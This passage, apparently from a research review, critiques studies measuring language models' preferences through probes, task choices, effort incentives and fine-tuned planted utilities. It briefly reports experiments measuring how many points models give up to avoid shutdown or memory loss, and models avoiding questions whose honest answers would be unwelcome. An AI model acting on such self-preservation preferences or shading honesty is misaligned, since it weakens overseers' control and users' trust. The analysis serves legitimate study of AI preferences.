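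Factual questions provide a useful control. In the mixture fits of *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, a single ranking was enough for two of the seven models when they compared the populations of American cities. Their answers express beliefs about cities, not a desire for cities to be large. A model's answer to "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" could also express a belief, for example about which outcome most people would call better. Researchers could test this by asking "Which would most people prefer?" about the same pairs. If the two rankings were the same, the fitted utilities might measure only the model's beliefs about people's tastes.

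### Looking for utilities inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities in the models' internal computations. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to predict some other quantity. The group trained probes to predict the average and variance of each outcome's utility from the hidden states for that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes accounted for the choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. The group calls this direct evidence that the models represent utilities.

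The probes aren't independent evidence, because the group trained them on the same choices it used to fit the utilities. If those choices came from a habit that exists only in A-or-B questions, the probes would pick up whatever in the hidden states correlates with that habit. A model also computes its answers from its hidden states, so those states must contain whatever determines the answers.

The probes work from one outcome at a time, so much of what determines a choice seems to be present before the model compares the two outcomes. This suggests the model gives each outcome something like a score. But the score could measure how pleasant the description sounds or how many people would approve of it.

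Probes can also overfit. The hidden states of a large model typically contain thousands of numbers, and the list has only 500 outcomes, so a probe can usually match any 500 utilities exactly, even random ones. A fair test has to use outcomes the probe wasn't trained on. Leaving out pairs isn't enough, because the probe may have learned the utilities of both outcomes from other pairs.

Researchers could get more independent evidence by training a probe on A-or-B answers and using it to predict a different kind of behaviour, such as which tasks the model takes on. They could also shift the model's hidden states along the direction the probe identifies and check whether its behaviour in those tasks changes as the utilities predict.

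### Answers to open questions

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities predict free-text answers. In one question, they asked the model which single painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often.

A choice from a long list is harder to predict than a choice between two options, so 60% may be a better result than it looks beside 94%. Suppose there are ten paintings, and a model chooses its favourite over each of the others 90% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, the favourite's odds against each rival are 9 to 1. If the same odds hold when all ten are available, the favourite has a weight of 9 and its nine rivals have a weight of 1 each, so the model names the favourite 9/18 = 50% of the time. A random guess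 would pick the favourite 10% of the time. To judge whether 60% is a good result, researchers would need to know what the fitted utilities predict for the same lists.

Free text removes the letters and the fixed order of the options, so agreement between the two formats can't come from a habit of favoring a particular letter or position. It could still come from fame rather than preference. If one painting is much more famous than the rest, a model might name it in both formats because it appears most often in the training text. An answer about an imaginary fire also shows only what the model would say. Hung's comparison of five formats suggests that even this much agreement isn't guaranteed.

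### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. They ran three experiments:

- The model chose between a short version of a task and one with twice as many items.
- It chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 180 questions that people had posted on the website Quora and 20 synthetic ones.
- It chose between two work assignments from GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations, and started on the one it chose. The researchers cut off its work after 300 tokens to save money, but the model didn't know this when it chose.

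More capable models had stronger preferences and, at least on the questions, fewer preference cycles. The researchers measured strength by how far the fitted choice probabilities were from 50% after removing position effects. Strength correlated with capability at 0.51 for the questions and 0.55 for the assignments. The trends that Mazeika and colleagues found in hypothetical choices therefore also appear, at least partly, when models act on their choices.

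The preferences were often strong. A model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question typically differed by more than 600 Elo points, enough for the model to pick the favourite about 97% of the time. Models preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgements or recommending products. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking.

The researchers let models write whatever they wanted, then used a language model to compose 20 synthetic questions that would lead to similar text. Nearly every model preferred these to all nine categories of questions from people, so what models write freely seems to predict which questions they choose. But the same study found that models prefer well-written questions, so the preference may instead reflect how well the language model wrote the synthetic ones. A fairer comparison would also have a language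 model rewrite the Quora questions.

What models do when left alone also depends on the setting. A language model classified 84% of their essays as "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. When the researchers instead gave the models web access and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

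In the experiment on length, the models had three tedious tasks (sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and three creative ones (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). For the same amount of output, they usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models are averse to tedium. However, all three tedious tasks have right answers and the creative ones don't, so a model might choose a shorter list because it is less likely to make a mistake. A tedious task with no wrong answers would help separate the two explanations.

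### Whether the choice has consequences for the model

Wang and colleagues argue that their models' choices have real consequences for the models, because the models have to do the tasks and know it. They compare the design to economic experiments in which people's choices determine what they receive. Those payments give people a reason to choose carefully because they want money. But sorting words instead of writing metaphors matters to a model only if it already cares which it does, and that is what the experiment is meant to find out. So the requirement to do the task can't guarantee a sincere answer in the way that a payment can.

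But because the model has to do the task it chooses, the experiments observe which work it actually takes on, not just what it says it would do. People who give an AI system some discretion will want to know this. The experiments also fit the group's own definition of a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. Researchers could find out how much the requirement affects choices by asking about the same pairs of tasks with and without it. If the answers matched, hypothetical questions, which take less work, would be enough to predict which tasks a model takes on.

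Another way to raise the stakes is to make the model give something up. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment from *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) in which a model plays a game for points but is penalized, for example by being shut down, if it earns the maximum.

Researchers can use a model's trade-offs to predict its other choices. Suppose a model would give up 8 points to avoid being shut down but only 3 to avoid losing its memory. If it has to choose between the two, it should choose to lose its memory. Researchers can also vary how bad the outcome is. A model that gives up as many points to avoid a one-minute shutdown as to avoid permanent deletion is probably reacting to the topic of shutdown rather than its severity.

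The results are hard to interpret because the points and the shutdown are both part of an artificial game, and Wang and colleagues classify the results as stated preferences. A model that always chooses the option with the most points may not mind being shut down, or it may not believe the threat, or it may simply be following the instruction to earn points.

### Offering preferred outcomes as incentives

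A model that really wants an outcome might work harder to bring it about. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman, who cite this study, ran a more controlled test of performance.

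Each of the seven models whose utilities had been fitted wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The prompt had two versions that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models then compared the texts from the two versions without seeing what the sponsor had offered.

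Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 of these comparisons. The panel picked a winner in 3,865 of them and tied on the rest. Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

This result would mean little if the models couldn't write any better or the panel couldn't tell. Zhou and Ackerman therefore made other changes to the prompts and judged the results in the same way:

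| Prompt | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a preferred outcome | Offers an outcome from the bottom third | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Urges the model to make its best effort | The same prompt without the plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Offers a harmful outcome | Offers no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

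The plea for effort produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also made the reports on technical failures about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome made them less than two words longer.

Further checks gave similar results. Offering a preferred outcome worked no better than the ordinary prompt, which the plea had easily beaten, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. On a set of programming problems, the models succeeded 57.7% of the time when the prompt offered a preferred outcome, 59.5% when it offered one they ranked low, and 57.3% when it offered nothing.

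The data don't rule out a small effect. The top of the confidence interval, 53.6%, is about an eighth as far above chance as the result for the plea. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, texts for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time, the highest rate of any tenth. But the rate didn't rise steadily with the gap, and the overall trend wasn't significant.

### Why the incentives may have failed

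Zhou and Ackerman conclude that pairwise questions do not uncover desires that motivate a model's behaviour. If they are right, the fitted utilities describe only how a model answers a certain kind of question, which would undermine the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

The other reading is that the preferences are real but the incentive couldn't work, perhaps because the models didn't believe the offer. Suppose a model thinks extra effort would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, but sees only a 1% chance that the sponsor exists and will pay. Extra effort then raises the chance of the outcome by only 0.1 percentage points, so even a strong preference would give the model little reason to try harder. As with the decisions about patients, the experiment tests the model's preferences and beliefs together.

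The result for harmful outcomes is some evidence against this explanation because it shows that the models took account of what the sponsor offered. But they may have reacted without believing anyone would fund the harm. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and a model might write worse whenever its prompt contains such material. Researchers could check by asking each model how likely it thinks the sponsor is to pay, then repeating the test with more credible offers.

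The models may also not have been in the habit of adjusting their effort to the stakes. A translator might much prefer saving 60 pandas to saving one, yet translate with equal care for either cause because she works to the same standard on every job. Her preference would affect which jobs she accepts, but not how well she does them. The models could write texts that the panel liked better when given a plea for effort, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because a plea is an instruction and developers train models to follow instructions. If models resemble the translator, Wang and colleagues could find strong preferences between tasks while Zhou and Ackerman find no effect on quality.

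Another problem is that many of the low-ranked outcomes are good. In three of the four subjects, every outcome is a rescue, and the lowest-ranked include saving one person. Utilities fitted to pairwise choices have no natural zero, so they can't show whether a low-ranked outcome is bad or just less good. Both versions of the prompt may therefore have offered something worth working for.

This objection applies less to the policy outcomes, whose rankings run from measures such as expanding support for poor families to a total ban on abortion. Wins did not increase significantly with the utility gap in any subject, including policy. The models also did no better with a preferred outcome than with none, so good outcomes at the bottom of the rankings can't be the whole explanation.

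A better test might let the model act on its preference without having to work harder. For example, it could choose between a competition with a task it likes and a low-ranked outcome, and one with a task it dislikes and a high-ranked outcome. Researchers could fit utilities to the tasks and outcomes separately, then check whether the model accepts a task it likes less when the difference between the outcomes is large enough.

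### Planting a known utility

A failed prediction counts against a preference only if the test would have detected the preference in a chooser who had it. Researchers can create such a chooser by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change its behaviour. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster used fine-tuning to check their method of measuring attitudes to risk. The method values a portfolio with an expected return of μ and a standard deviation of σ, both in per cent, at

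μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a higher β means more caution. Take a choice between a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 30%. If β is 0.0045, the portfolios are worth 4.44 and 3.66, so the chooser should prefer the safer one. If β is 0.0001, they are worth 4.99 and 7.90, so the chooser should prefer the riskier one.

Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards each of these values. The training changed the model until the gap between its scores for "A" and "B" was close to the difference in utility multiplied by a constant. They then estimated β from choices between portfolios that they hadn't used in the training:

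| | β |
|---|---|
| Original model, estimate | 0.009 |
| Cautious target | 0.0045 |
| Cautious copy, estimate | 0.00456 |
| Nearly risk-neutral target | 0.0001 |
| Nearly risk-neutral copy, estimate | 0.000087 |

The estimates miss the targets by about 1% and 13%. Both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals implied by Buchanan and Foster's own standard errors, although they state that both lie within them. The misses are still tiny compared with the change from the original model, so the method can recover a utility function of this form from a model trained to follow one.

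The training used the same formula as the estimation, so the exercise can't show what happens when a model's preferences take another form. A harder check would be to train a model to follow a rule that the formula doesn't describe, such as rejecting every portfolio with a standard deviation above 30% and choosing the highest return among the rest. If the method still produced a plausible β and a good fit, researchers would have to interpret its results for ordinary models more carefully.

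Recovering β also doesn't require the model to be coherent in other ways. With an earlier training method, Buchanan and Foster recovered both values about as accurately as with their final one, but adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed the odds between the original two. On the diagnostic for this effect, where 1 is perfect, the cautious model scored 0.59 and the nearly risk-neutral one 0.36. The final method penalised such changes during training, and the scores rose to 0.80 and 0.95. A model can therefore fail a coherence test even when its attitude to risk has been measured accurately, and it can do well on the test because its developers trained it to.

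Planted preferences could also help explain why the incentives failed. Researchers could train one copy of a model to favour certain outcomes only when it answers A-or-B questions, and another to work harder for the same outcomes when it solves programming problems. Both copies would then enter the writing competitions. If even the copy trained to work harder wrote no better for its favoured outcomes, the competitions would probably be a poor test of motivation. If that copy wrote better and the other didn't, the original result would be stronger evidence that the models' rankings do not affect how hard they work.
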